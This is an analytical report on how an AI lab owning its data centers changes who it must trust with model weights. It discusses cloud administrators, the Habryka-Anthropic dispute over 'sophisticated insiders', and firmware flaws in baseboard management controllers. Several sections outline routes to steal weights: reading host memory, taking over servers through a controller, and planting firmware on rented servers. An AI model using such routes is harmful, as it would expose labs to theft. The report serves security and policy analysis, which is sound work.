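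On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard has claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Reuters described the UAE strike as the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data center, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports that a drone strike also hit the Russian company's site in Vladimir.

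A strike like this mainly stops the machines, but drives in the wrecked building can still be readable. Whoever clears the rubble may be able to take them, so encrypting the drives and keeping the keys elsewhere still matters.

### How ownership can add dependencies

Owning a campus removes some threats to availability. A cloud provider can no longer end the contract, and the lab doesn't have to share its power supply with other customers. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) studies attacks in which tenants of a shared data center synchronize their workloads so that the swings in their power use add up and strain the supply. A lab alone on its site avoids that risk.

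But the lab takes on dependencies that a cloud provider would otherwise manage. If it builds a gas-fired power plant on the site, it needs a pipeline, a gas supplier, spare parts from the turbine manufacturer and people who can run the plant. Whether the plant makes the power supply more reliable depends on whether the site can run on either the plant or the grid alone, or needs both. If each fails 1% of the time, independently of the other, a site that can run on either loses power 0.01% of the time, while a site that needs both to carry the full load falls short about 2% of the time. Even the first arrangement may be less reliable than this calculation, because one faulty controller can leave a site without either source, as the London outage showed.

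Concentration is a bigger problem for a lab that has most of its accelerators on one campus. AWS says that after the Gulf strikes, most of its customers were able to resume work in other regions from backups or data they could still reach. A lab with a single campus could keep an encrypted copy of its weights elsewhere fairly cheaply, but it could not run the model without finding replacement accelerators. Renting them in a hurry would bring a cloud operator back into the TCB for secrecy.

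A second campus would help, but it would add administrators, technicians and guards who might have access to the weights. The lab also needs permission to build it. In September 2026, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data center applications, DCD reported, and in October a state senator proposed a three-year moratorium across Virginia. Either measure could leave a lab dependent on the site it already has, though neither, as described, would shut down an existing site.

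## The cloud operator's software and administrators

Whoever administers the servers can log in to them, unlike a utility or a fiber carrier. When a lab rents its machines, the administrator is usually the cloud company. A lab that runs the machines itself no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators, and this is the dependency that most clearly disappears.

### How an operator could reach the weights

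On a virtual machine, the lab's software runs on top of the operator's. The hypervisor, the host program that divides a physical server into virtual machines, allocates memory to each one and can normally read that memory. Cloud companies use this ability for routine work, such as moving a running virtual machine to another server before a repair. The decrypted weights usually pass through main memory on their way to the accelerators. An administrator with full control of the host could copy them from memory, and the lab's software inside the virtual machine would probably record nothing unusual.

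Operators try to limit this risk. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, so that no Amazon employee can log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this protection. The customer still has to trust Amazon to install that design on every server and keep it intact through updates. Confidential computing, which encrypts or isolates data while the machine uses it, is meant to reduce the need for that trust.

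An operator's administrator might be able to get the weights without reading the server's memory. The operator runs the account system that controls what each login can do, so someone with enough authority could create a login or give an existing one more rights. Labs often keep their encryption keys in a key service run by the same operator, which decrypts data for any request the account system has approved. Encryption then protects the weights from someone who steals a disk, but not from someone who can approve requests. Keeping the keys elsewhere doesn't protect the weights while the model is running.

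A cloud storage service typically keeps several copies of each file so that a broken drive doesn't destroy it, and a lab may add its own backups and snapshots. Each copy needs protection, and when the lab deletes a file, it relies on the operator to erase every copy.

Large operators usually restrict what their engineers can do day to day. But engineers need more access when something breaks, so operators also have emergency procedures that grant it for a short time. In a widespread outage, many engineers may use these procedures at once, and a dishonest one would have a good excuse for being on the lab's servers. The operator can log each use and show the lab the log, but the lab has to trust the operator to keep it honestly.

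A lab's own security measures do little against these routes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's models, lists several such measures. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights. Users with privileged cloud access must authenticate again every hour. Network limits slow transfers out of sensitive environments.

These measures help against someone who has stolen a lab employee's login. An administrator at the cloud operator who copies memory from the host doesn't need a login, and the lab's transfer limits may not apply to a copy that stays inside the operator's network. Anthropic also prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, but it enforces this rule with policy tools that the cloud operator maintains.

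### Administrators the customer doesn't know about

A customer may not know who an operator's administrators are. In 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain highly sensitive computer systems for the US Defense Department.

The US Defense Department allows only US citizens with security clearances to access its most sensitive data. Since 2011, cloud companies that want to sell to the US government have also had to explain how they would screen the people who work with its data. To satisfy the department, Microsoft used "digital escorts", US citizens with clearances who supervised foreign engineers' work. But ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the technical expertise to police that work. They therefore could not always tell whether a command was a repair or an attack.

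Pentagon officials failed to notice the arrangement under three presidents, according to ProPublica. Microsoft says it disclosed the practice to the government, but ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon, and it does not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. Microsoft later confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, a separate service for government customers.

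Microsoft has stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department but declined to say whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace them. In September 2025, the department banned its cloud vendors from using China-based personnel on its systems and told them to keep records of the maintenance their foreign engineers perform, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

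The Defense Department had strict citizenship rules, a written security plan and contracts worth a great deal to Microsoft, yet it didn't know who was maintaining its systems. An AI lab probably knows even less about its suppliers' staff, so if it tried to count the people who can reach its weights, it could miss a whole group of them. This evidence doesn't prove that an engineer in China stole anything, or that Microsoft maintains the machines that run AI models in the same way.

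### Legal orders to the operator

Foreign staff can also bring foreign governments into the trusted computing base. ProPublica reported that Chinese law gives officials broad authority to collect data, and that experts say Chinese citizens and companies can hardly refuse a direct request from the security forces. An honest engineer with access to a server might therefore have to use that access on a government's behalf.

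Cloud operators also receive orders from their own governments. A US court can order an operator to hand over customer data that it controls, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 this can include data stored abroad. The court can also temporarily forbid the operator to tell the customer, so a lab might learn about an order for its files only after the operator had complied. If the lab has encrypted the files and holds the keys itself, the operator can hand over only the encrypted version. A government could still try to make the operator capture the weights while the model is running, though it is uncertain how far courts would allow that.

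When a lab runs its own machines and stores no copies elsewhere, a government order for the weights has to go to the lab. The lab can then challenge the order in court, but the government could still obtain the weights. If the site is in another country, the lab also has to deal with that country's courts and police, whether it owns the building or leases it.

### The November 2025 dispute

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, started a public argument about whether Anthropic had promised more security than its cloud suppliers could provide. In a post there, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he argued that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers.

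Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, which applied at the time, set an "ASL-3 Security Standard" for models above certain capability levels. Under this standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. The promise didn't cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop novel attacks.

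Amazon and Google offered Claude, Anthropic's model, in many regions of their clouds, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host it too. Habryka inferred that many of the three companies' ordinary data centers held copies of the weights. A senior executive at any of them could order an espionage team to take a copy. With that backing, the team could alter the access logs or have a new copy of the model start on a server it controlled. Habryka thought a competent team with unlimited physical access to the server could extract the weights without much difficulty.

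If Habryka was right, Anthropic had promised protection from corporate espionage teams but couldn't protect its weights from teams at three of the companies with the most reason to want them. He didn't think the exception for ten well-resourced groups applied, because the theft would not need novel attacks and because, if Amazon and Google were sophisticated enough to qualify, so were many more than ten organizations. He objected mainly to the mismatch between Anthropic's policy and its practice, and didn't consider its conduct especially reckless.

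Much of this argument relied on inference. Habryka knew where Anthropic sold Claude, but not what its contracts required of the cloud companies. Anthropic might have negotiated cameras, logs or special hardware that it didn't discuss in public. Habryka thought this unlikely, partly because Anthropic's own paper on protecting running models recommended measures that few data centers had adopted.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including clouds, but he couldn't discuss specific partners. Habryka then asked whether this meant that no cloud supplier could extract the weights, even with its executives' support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that a May 2025 update to the policy, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", had dealt with the concern.

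Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the update put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. He later led the work on the policy's next major version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Habryka also thought a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A critic on Twitter replied that a company like Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain, and that its executives could go to prison.

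Habryka answered with a hypothetical. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's value depends on having the best model, a theft makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The theft would add 3% to Microsoft's value on average, so it would be profitable only if getting caught cost the company less than 30% of its value. The calculation leaves out prison, which executives would presumably weigh more heavily than the share price. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a case where a large company took such a risk anyway.

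### Who counts as an insider

The update that Clinton and Karnofsky relied on changed a footnote. In it, Anthropic promised strong controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Many of a cloud company's engineers, and perhaps its executives, would be sophisticated insiders, if they count as insiders at all.

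Habryka thought that only an employee of Anthropic, or at most a contractor, could be an insider. The policy's wording supports this reading. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the small number of "employees" who might be capable of stealing a model as the reason for the exclusion.

Karnofsky read "insider" more broadly, citing a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He argued that it is natural to group people with authorized access together because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons, whoever employs them. RAND's report on weight security, which both sides treated as relevant, didn't settle the matter. One commenter found a phrase in it that implied insiders could include people other than employees, but noted that the report almost always gave employees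 as the example.

The two readings produce very different numbers of people whom the policy doesn't promise to stop.

| Who made the estimate | Whom it counts | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka | Everyone who is a "sophisticated insider" if cloud companies' staff are included | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Habryka | The group that Habryka and other readers had expected the policy to exclude | 50 to 100 |
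| Karnofsky | People outside Anthropic with authorized access to the weights | Fewer than inside Anthropic, and not thousands |
| Habryka, later in the discussion | People with both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights | Hundreds, or perhaps only tens |

Neither Habryka nor Karnofsky published a list of the people behind these figures. The largest gap arises because Habryka counted people who could get at the machines, while Karnofsky counted people with permission to access the weights. Habryka's kind of count is the relevant one for a trusted computing base, because a thief doesn't need permission. It should still exclude anyone whom technical barriers would stop, but an outsider can't tell how many people they would stop.

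Karnofsky then explained that "sophisticated insider" was meant to refer to people with authorized access to the weights, and that it was unclear why the footnote mentioned access to systems instead. This helped Habryka's case, because most people who run a cloud company's data centers aren't authorized to access the weights. On Karnofsky's reading, the exclusion didn't apply to them, so Anthropic had promised to protect the weights from them.

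Karnofsky accepted that the policy covered this group, including partners' employees who have physical access to the machines. He did not know every detail, but his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. Habryka thought this was probably false. Their disagreement had shifted from a definition to whether a cloud company's staff could actually extract the weights. The evidence that would settle this is in confidential contracts and security reviews.

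### Later versions of the policy

Habryka suggested that Anthropic fix the policy by openly exempting its major compute providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it clearly.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but did not resolve the ambiguity. It still claimed, in the Risk Report it published under the new version, to protect its ASL-3 models against most non-state attackers, including corporate espionage, but not against sophisticated insiders. The report's definition of sophisticated insiders was almost unchanged and did not mention suppliers' staff.

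But Anthropic's reason for the exclusion had changed. In May 2025, it argued that its models weren't dangerous enough to warrant protection against these insiders. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had made so far.

The July 2026 version of the policy drops the old list of attackers. For the stage when AI can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers stop even malicious insiders with the highest levels of access from using models to cause a catastrophe. It suggests controls on employees and contractors, including the chief executive. It doesn't mention cloud companies' staff, though some might count as contractors. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

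In the same recommendations, Anthropic suggests that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights. Google develops frontier models and also hosts Claude, so under such a regime Anthropic might not have to defend its weights against Google at all. Anthropic would then be trusting Google openly, which would resolve Habryka's complaint.

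### When the lab runs the machines

A lab that runs its own machines does not have to decide whether a cloud company's executives count as insiders, because those executives have no authority over the people who administer the lab's servers. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming that a lab running its own machines keeps every copy of its weights on them.

| Possible way to the weights | On a cloud company's machines | On machines the lab runs |
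|---|---|---|
| Host software | The operator's engineers control it | The lab's engineers control it |
| Account and key systems | The operator runs the account system and often the key service | The lab runs both |
| Emergency access | The operator's on-call engineers | The lab's on-call engineers |
| Other tenants | One could break out of its own virtual machine | None, unless the lab rents out spare capacity |
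| A competitor's executives | They may be able to give orders to the administrators | They have no authority over the administrators |
| Legal orders | The operator may have to comply without telling the lab | The lab receives the order |

Other tenants and a competitor's executives are the only parties that an AI lab can entirely stop having to trust by owning its data centers. The lab still needs host software, accounts, keys and emergency access, so its own staff take over the cloud operator's role.

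Few labs can keep every copy of their weights on machines they run. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, and it supplies a version for national security work on Amazon's secret and top secret clouds. Many customers presumably prefer to buy Claude from a cloud company they already use. Even if Anthropic trained Claude in its own data centers, it would still have to trust those cloud operators with any model they host. But the operators could no longer copy an unfinished model or interfere with its training, and Anthropic could keep its most sensitive models off their machines.

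On its own machines, the lab needs cluster software to start jobs, move data and replace failed servers, and whoever administers that software can potentially reach every model on the cluster. In 2024, Anthropic described plans to end permanent high-privilege access to its weights. Employees would get only temporary access, after giving a reason, confirming their identity with a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. When a lab rents machines, rules like these cover its own engineers but not the operator's engineers, who run the underlying systems. A lab that owns its machines has to extend the rules to the people who run the hosts, the key service and the approval system itself, since whoever runs the approval system could otherwise approve their own requests.

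A lab's own access system can fail too. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used models that weren't part of their work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, though Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The contractors could only send requests to the models and didn't get the weights. Moving the servers into Anthropic's own data center wouldn't have stopped them, because they got in through the company's own system for outside workers.

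The lab can at least vet, monitor and dismiss its own administrators, which it can't do with a cloud company's, but its monitoring may have gaps. ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, notes that offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. In its July policy, Anthropic planned to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behavior by insiders, including its own AI systems. A lab that lets AI agents administer its cluster would have to include them in its trusted computing base.

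Administrators on the lab's payroll are insiders on both Habryka's reading and Karnofsky's. Those with access to the weights are also "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic excluded in February 2026 from the threats its ASL-3 protections cover. If Anthropic replaced Amazon's administrators with its own, it would therefore rely on people its stated protections clearly don't guard against.

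## Management controllers and the networks that reach them

An administrator can usually reach a server either by logging in to its operating system or by going through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's board that works even when the operating system has crashed or hasn't been installed yet. A neocloud that rents out whole servers usually keeps control of the BMCs. A lab that runs its own servers controls the BMCs itself, but the BMC firmware still comes from other companies.

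### What a management controller does

Suppose a server stops responding and the engineer on call is 500 miles away. The engineer can turn the server off and on again through its baseboard management controller (BMC), which has its own processor, its own software and usually its own network port. If that doesn't help, the engineer can open a remote console, which shows what a monitor plugged into the server would show and sends the engineer's keystrokes to the server. The engineer can also attach a virtual disk, a file on a distant computer that appears to the server as a drive, and start the server from it to reinstall the operating system. The BMC also lets the engineer update firmware and change which software the server loads first.

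The BMC works beneath the operating system, so the operating system's passwords, logs and security software offer little protection against someone who misuses the BMC. CISA (2023) and the National Security Agency warned that organizations often neglect to give these controllers strong passwords, firmware updates and separate networks.

Operators normally connect BMCs to an out-of-band network, separate from the networks that carry the computing work. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, places BMCs under a "management zone", where administrators also schedule jobs, manage logins and monitor the machines. An attacker who takes over an administrator's computer in this zone may be able to reach every BMC on the site.

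### Other controllers in the rack

A rack of AI servers contains several kinds of management controller. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for its DGX and HGX systems covers both the BMC and the HMC, which manages the board that holds the accelerators. NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, which are small computers themselves, have their own BMC. The switches that connect the servers typically have management controllers too, as do the power shelves, which convert incoming electricity for the rack.

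An attacker who takes over a power shelf's controller can shut down a rack but can't read anything from it. The controller on an accelerator board can reset the accelerators and send them new firmware, although they should reject firmware that their maker didn't sign. The server's own BMC is the most useful to a thief because it controls how the operating system starts.

Every controller needs updates. A lab with 10,000 servers, each with a BMC, an HMC and one BlueField card, has 30,000 controllers to keep current, not counting those in switches and power shelves. Updates can also fail, and NVIDIA lists a bug in which a failed update can leave part of a BlueField card's firmware stuck as "pending" until someone resets it or cycles the card's power.

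### From the management network to the weights

To attack a server through its BMC, an attacker must first get onto the management network, perhaps with a stolen password or through an administrator's infected laptop. The attacker must then log in to the BMC or exploit a flaw that bypasses the login. After that, the attacker can usually reach the server's operating system.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers tested firmware from AMI, whose BMC software many server makers use. The team found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working attacks. With full control of a BMC, they got into the server's operating system without a password. Secure Boot, which lets a server start only approved software, was off on the test machine, but the team confirmed that an attacker could turn it off through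 the BMC. The firmware also lacked several memory protections that are standard in modern software.

Control of the operating system doesn't immediately give an attacker the weights. While a model runs, its weights sit mostly in high-bandwidth memory, which chip makers package with the accelerator. A BMC normally has no direct connection to that memory, but it can often read the server's main memory, which the weights usually pass through first. An attacker who controls the operating system can also copy data out of the accelerators the same way legitimate software does.

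If the attacker has to restart the server to take it over, the accelerators lose their contents, and the attacker must wait for the server to load the weights again. A restart also interrupts a training run, which might alert the lab. But Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so engineers may treat one more restart as routine.

One server may hold only part of a large model. To get the rest, the attacker would have to take over more servers or use the first server's access to the lab's storage. The attacker would then have to send the copy out of the building. A BMC's network port commonly runs at 1 gigabit per second, so a terabyte would take at least two hours, and longer if the BMC's small processor couldn't keep up. The server's main network connection is much faster, but the lab is more likely to monitor and limit it. Confidential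 computing, if it works as designed, would also keep the weights encrypted even if an attacker controlled the server's operating system.

Sabotage is much easier. An attacker can use a BMC to switch a server off, restart it endlessly or damage its firmware so badly that the server never starts again. The BMC therefore threatens availability directly, but it threatens secrecy mainly by helping an attacker take over the server. It also threatens integrity, since whoever controls the operating system can alter the training software or the weights.

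### Firmware from an earlier customer

Instead of breaking into a rented server, an attacker can rent it before the victim does. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security tools, tested whether one customer could leave altered firmware on a server for the next (*The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services*, 2019).

Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, made a harmless one-bit change to a comment in its BMC firmware, and created an extra administrator account on the BMC. It then returned the server and rented others until it got the same one back, which it recognized by serial number. IBM had deleted the extra account, but the altered firmware was still there. The BMC's main password hadn't changed, and its logs still contained a record of the previous customer's activity. Eclypsium named the problem "Cloudborne" and thought it was common to many providers.

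The test was easier than an attack on a particular lab would be. Eclypsium chose a data center with only a few servers of the right type so that it could get the same one back, while an attacker usually can't choose who rents a server next. Eclypsium also didn't take anything from another customer. But someone who wanted weights from any one large AI developer could alter many servers at a neocloud that mostly serves AI companies and wait for such a developer to rent one.

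IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium gave it 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. According to SC Media, IBM argued that a BMC's limited processing power and memory make such attacks difficult. IBM also said that each customer's BMCs had their own private network and that it had found no sign of malicious use. Eclypsium replied that a BMC, however slow its processor, has more control over a server than the operating system does. Eclypsium's argument seems stronger for an AI lab, because even a slow BMC could give an attacker control of a server that processes the weights.

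IBM announced that it would reinstall the factory firmware on every BMC before giving a server to another customer. This should remove altered BMC firmware, but customers have to rely on the provider to do it every time, and the firmware on drives and network cards must be reinstalled too. Eclypsium had reported the problem in September 2018 and said it still saw no fix on February 16, 2019, ten days before it published. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson still listed rented bare-metal servers as a way for attackers to plant firmware in AI data centers.

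### A flaw that many brands share

Servers from different vendors often run BMC firmware from the same company. AMI's firmware is in millions of devices, including products from NVIDIA, Dell, HPE and Lenovo, according to SecurityWeek. A single bug in it can therefore affect labs and cloud companies that share no other supplier.

In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC firmware, that lets an attacker skip the login and gain full administrator access. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirmed the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in the HPE Cray XD670 and in servers from Asus and ASRockRack, and warned that other products were probably affected. Eclypsium rated its severity 10 out of 10 for a BMC connected directly to the internet, and found roughly 1,000 exposed systems that might be vulnerable. For a BMC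 that only nearby machines can reach, it scored the flaw 9.6 on the same version of the scale. A separate management network lowered the score only slightly because the flaw is just as damaging once an attacker gets onto that network.

One compromised BMC might also be able to send commands to every other BMC on the same part of the network. Eclypsium warned that attackers could keep all of the servers those BMCs manage restarting, and that the operators couldn't stop it. At worst, the servers would stay down until someone set each one up again.

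Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published. On June 25, 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists July 16 as the deadline for federal agencies to address it. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. CISA's alert is evidence that criminals or spies attack BMCs, but it doesn't identify the attackers or the victims, so it isn't evidence that anyone has attacked an AI lab this way.

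AMI gave a patch to the server makers, which had to add it to their own firmware and release an update for each product. Operators then had to take their machines offline to install it. A lab that owns an affected server depends on both AMI and the server maker for the fix, as does a cloud company.

### Three rounds of fixes at Supermicro

Network isolation can't stop an attacker who reaches the BMC from inside the server. Eclypsium pointed out in 2019 that software on the server can often send commands to its BMC over internal connections that don't require a login. The main obstacle to installing malicious firmware this way is a signature check, in which the BMC verifies that the server maker approved the new firmware.

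Supermicro, which makes servers and motherboards, took more than a year to repair this check. In January 2025, it released a fix for a flaw that let someone with administrator access to a BMC install altered firmware. The security company Binarly then found a way around the fix. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reports this bypass as CVE-2025-7937, and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products as CVE-2025-6198. The second flaw also defeated the BMC's root of trust, which should stop altered firmware from running even if someone installs it.

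Supermicro patched both flaws, but Binarly bypassed both patches. Supermicro released a third round of patches in January 2026. Ivanov (2026) examined them in *Have you patched?* and concluded that they work.

The Hacker News (2025) listed the two September 2025 flaws as medium severity, at 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10, but Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) rated the first one high, at 7.2. Supermicro also gave 7.2 to both flaws it fixed in January 2026. Its list of affected products has more than 100 entries, and it knows of no malicious use.

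These scores are lower than AMI's because an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC before using the flaws. But a departing administrator, or a hacker with a stolen password, could use them to install firmware that still works after the lab changes every password and reinstalls every operating system.

Supermicro also kept the same signing keys. A company signs firmware with a secret key, and the BMC checks the signature with the matching public key. Because the keys haven't changed, the older, flawed firmware still has a valid signature. Other checks now block its installation, but Ivanov recommended new keys as a further safeguard. On one of the boards tested, the new check also runs in a less protected part of the BMC than the old one did, so an attacker with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass it.

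A lab that buys these servers can't replace the keys, so it has to trust Supermicro to keep them secret and to sign only genuine firmware. Anyone who stole the keys could make malicious firmware that the lab's BMCs would accept as genuine.

### New findings in 2026

In July 2026, Plumb reported in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management systems* that more than 36,000 BMCs were reachable from the internet and vulnerable to a flaw in IPMI, a standard for sending commands to BMCs. This was probably the same 2013 flaw that NVIDIA's researchers had found in AMI's firmware.

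In August, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Its scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet and another 120,000 devices on internal networks. At the DEF CON hacking conference, its researchers called IPMI a "sanctioned backdoor" into company networks, according to the headline of *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026).

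Most of the exposed machines probably belong to ordinary businesses rather than AI labs. A lab with a competent security team wouldn't connect its BMCs to the internet, so these counts are weak evidence of how easily an outsider could reach its servers. The new flaws matter more, because someone already on a lab's management network could use them to spread to other machines.

### What changes when the lab owns the servers

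Ownership solves some of these problems but not others. The table compares a lab that rents whole servers with one that buys new servers and runs them itself.

| Issue | Rented servers | Servers the lab owns and runs |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware from earlier customers | The provider has to find and remove it | There are no earlier customers |
| Administrator access to BMCs | The provider's engineers normally have it | The lab's engineers have it |
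| Isolation of the management network | The provider decides | The lab decides |
| Timing of patches | The provider chooses when to install them | The lab chooses, once the server maker releases them |
| Flaws in the firmware | Depend on the model of server | The same for the same model |
| Firmware authors and signing keys | The lab has to trust them | The lab still has to trust them |

Earlier customers are the only party in the table that disappears without a replacement, and only if the servers are new and used by the lab alone. A lab that leases used servers still has to worry about the previous user. If SpaceX later trained Grok on the Colossus II machines it rents to Anthropic, it would have to make sure no altered firmware remained on them.

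Eclypsium says new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware, and recommends that buyers check for known flaws and signs of tampering before using it.

The lab benefits most from controlling the network. If it puts the BMCs of 10,000 servers on one network, an attacker who takes over one BMC could try to reach the other 9,999. If the lab divides the network into 100 equal parts and blocks traffic between them, the attacker could directly reach only 99 others. The administrators' computers still need access to many parts, which makes them the obvious target. The lab can use those computers only for administration, require a hardware device for every login and record every command.

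A good cloud provider can do all of this too, and IBM said in 2019 that it already kept its customers' BMC networks apart. A lab that runs the network itself can check the separation and change it without asking anyone. It has this benefit if its own staff run the management network, whether or not it owns the building.

Controlling the timing of patches helps only if the lab installs them. Many BMC updates require downtime, which is expensive for AI servers. AMI's *The $7 Trillion Control Problem* contrasts taking a $10,000 server offline with taking a $2.5 million NVIDIA system offline. AMI sells management firmware and has an interest in making the problem sound expensive, but the difference in cost is real. An engineer in the middle of a long training run will be tempted to postpone an update, and a lab that runs its own machines has no outside provider to insist on it.

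The lab also has to learn about flaws before it can fix them. *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, by Chamorro and Weekly, describes how Cloudflare, an internet services company that manages its own fleet of servers, learned of critical flaws in its BMC software from a vendor. Cloudflare could decide how to respond because it operated the machines, but another company had written the flawed software.

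FAI found that even in a data center with a single owner and a single tenant, such as a lab's own campus, a compromise of the management systems could spread across a whole cluster. It recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive category of system, and vetting the companies that supply firmware. It also warns that firmware on accelerators, network cards and switches enlarges the trusted computing base, and that buyers have little bargaining power because so few companies make this equipment.

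### Standard servers or open firmware

A lab that doesn't want to depend on a server maker's BMC firmware can ask for OpenBMC, an open-source alternative. Its code is public, so the lab's engineers can look for flaws without having to reverse-engineer the firmware, as NVIDIA's team had to with AMI's. If the hardware allows it, the lab can also build its own version and sign it with its own keys. It then no longer needs the server maker to release a fix or keep a signing key secret.

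Open code can still have serious flaws. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), written for runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code, including one that let attackers bypass the login. A lab that builds its own version of OpenBMC could leave out the part that accepts IPMI commands over the network. On a standard server, the lab can often turn that part off in the settings, but it has to trust that the setting works.

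Many servers with OpenBMC run a modified version instead of the shared public one. AMI, which competes with some of the companies that adapt OpenBMC, says there are dozens of these versions, each with its own maintenance schedule. When the project publishes a fix, a lab using a vendor's version may still have to wait for that vendor to release it. A lab therefore learns little from the claim that a server runs OpenBMC unless the contract also gives the lab the complete source code and the right to install firmware it has signed itself.

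The chip inside the BMC also comes from a supplier, often the Taiwanese company ASPEED. Harish's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE 2019-6260* describes a flaw in two ASPEED models, the AST2400 and AST2500, that can let software on the server read and change the BMC's memory. IBM released new firmware for its Power servers to address the flaw. Open firmware would make such a fix easier to inspect, but the lab would still depend on ASPEED's design. A lab has little influence over which chip is used unless it designs its own servers, as Google does.

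If the lab builds its own firmware, it also has to trust new people. Its engineers would have to write and test updates for every model of server, and a few of them would hold keys that could sign malicious firmware for the whole fleet. The lab could keep the keys in a device that doesn't reveal them and require two people to approve each signature. But a small team that falls months behind on updates could leave the lab's BMCs less secure than a vendor's firmware would.

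## Builders, technicians and other people inside the facility

A person standing at a server can pull out a drive or plug in a new device, which a remote administrator cannot do. Thousands of people work inside a large data center over its lifetime. Most of them leave before the first server arrives, but what they build can stay in place for decades.

### Who builds and staffs a data center

A general contractor runs the construction site and hires other firms for most of the work. Electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists fit out the building, cabling crews lay the fiber, and installers bring in generators, chillers and racks. Many of these firms use subcontractors or agency workers, so whoever pays for the building may never learn the names of everyone who worked on it.

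Running a data center takes far fewer people than building one. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Meta expects more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction in El Paso, Texas, and more than 300 employees once the site is running. Microsoft expects over 6,000 construction jobs and "hundreds" of long-term jobs at its site in Pecos, Texas. Amazon's plans in northwest Louisiana include 2,250 construction jobs and 750 permanent ones.

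None of these numbers shows how many of the operating workers would be contractors. The share could be large, because companies commonly hire outside firms for security, cleaning and generator maintenance. A count of permanent jobs also leaves out occasional visitors, such as a manufacturer's engineer who services the chillers twice a year.

| Job | Usual access | Usual employer at a rented site | Usual employer at a site the lab runs |
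|---|---|---|---|
| Building trades | The whole building before the servers arrive | Contractors hired by the provider or landlord | Contractors hired by the lab or by a developer |
| Cabling crews and equipment installers | Cable routes, racks and power equipment | The provider's contractors and suppliers | The lab's contractors and suppliers |
| Server technicians | Servers, drives and cables | The provider or an agency | The lab or an agency |
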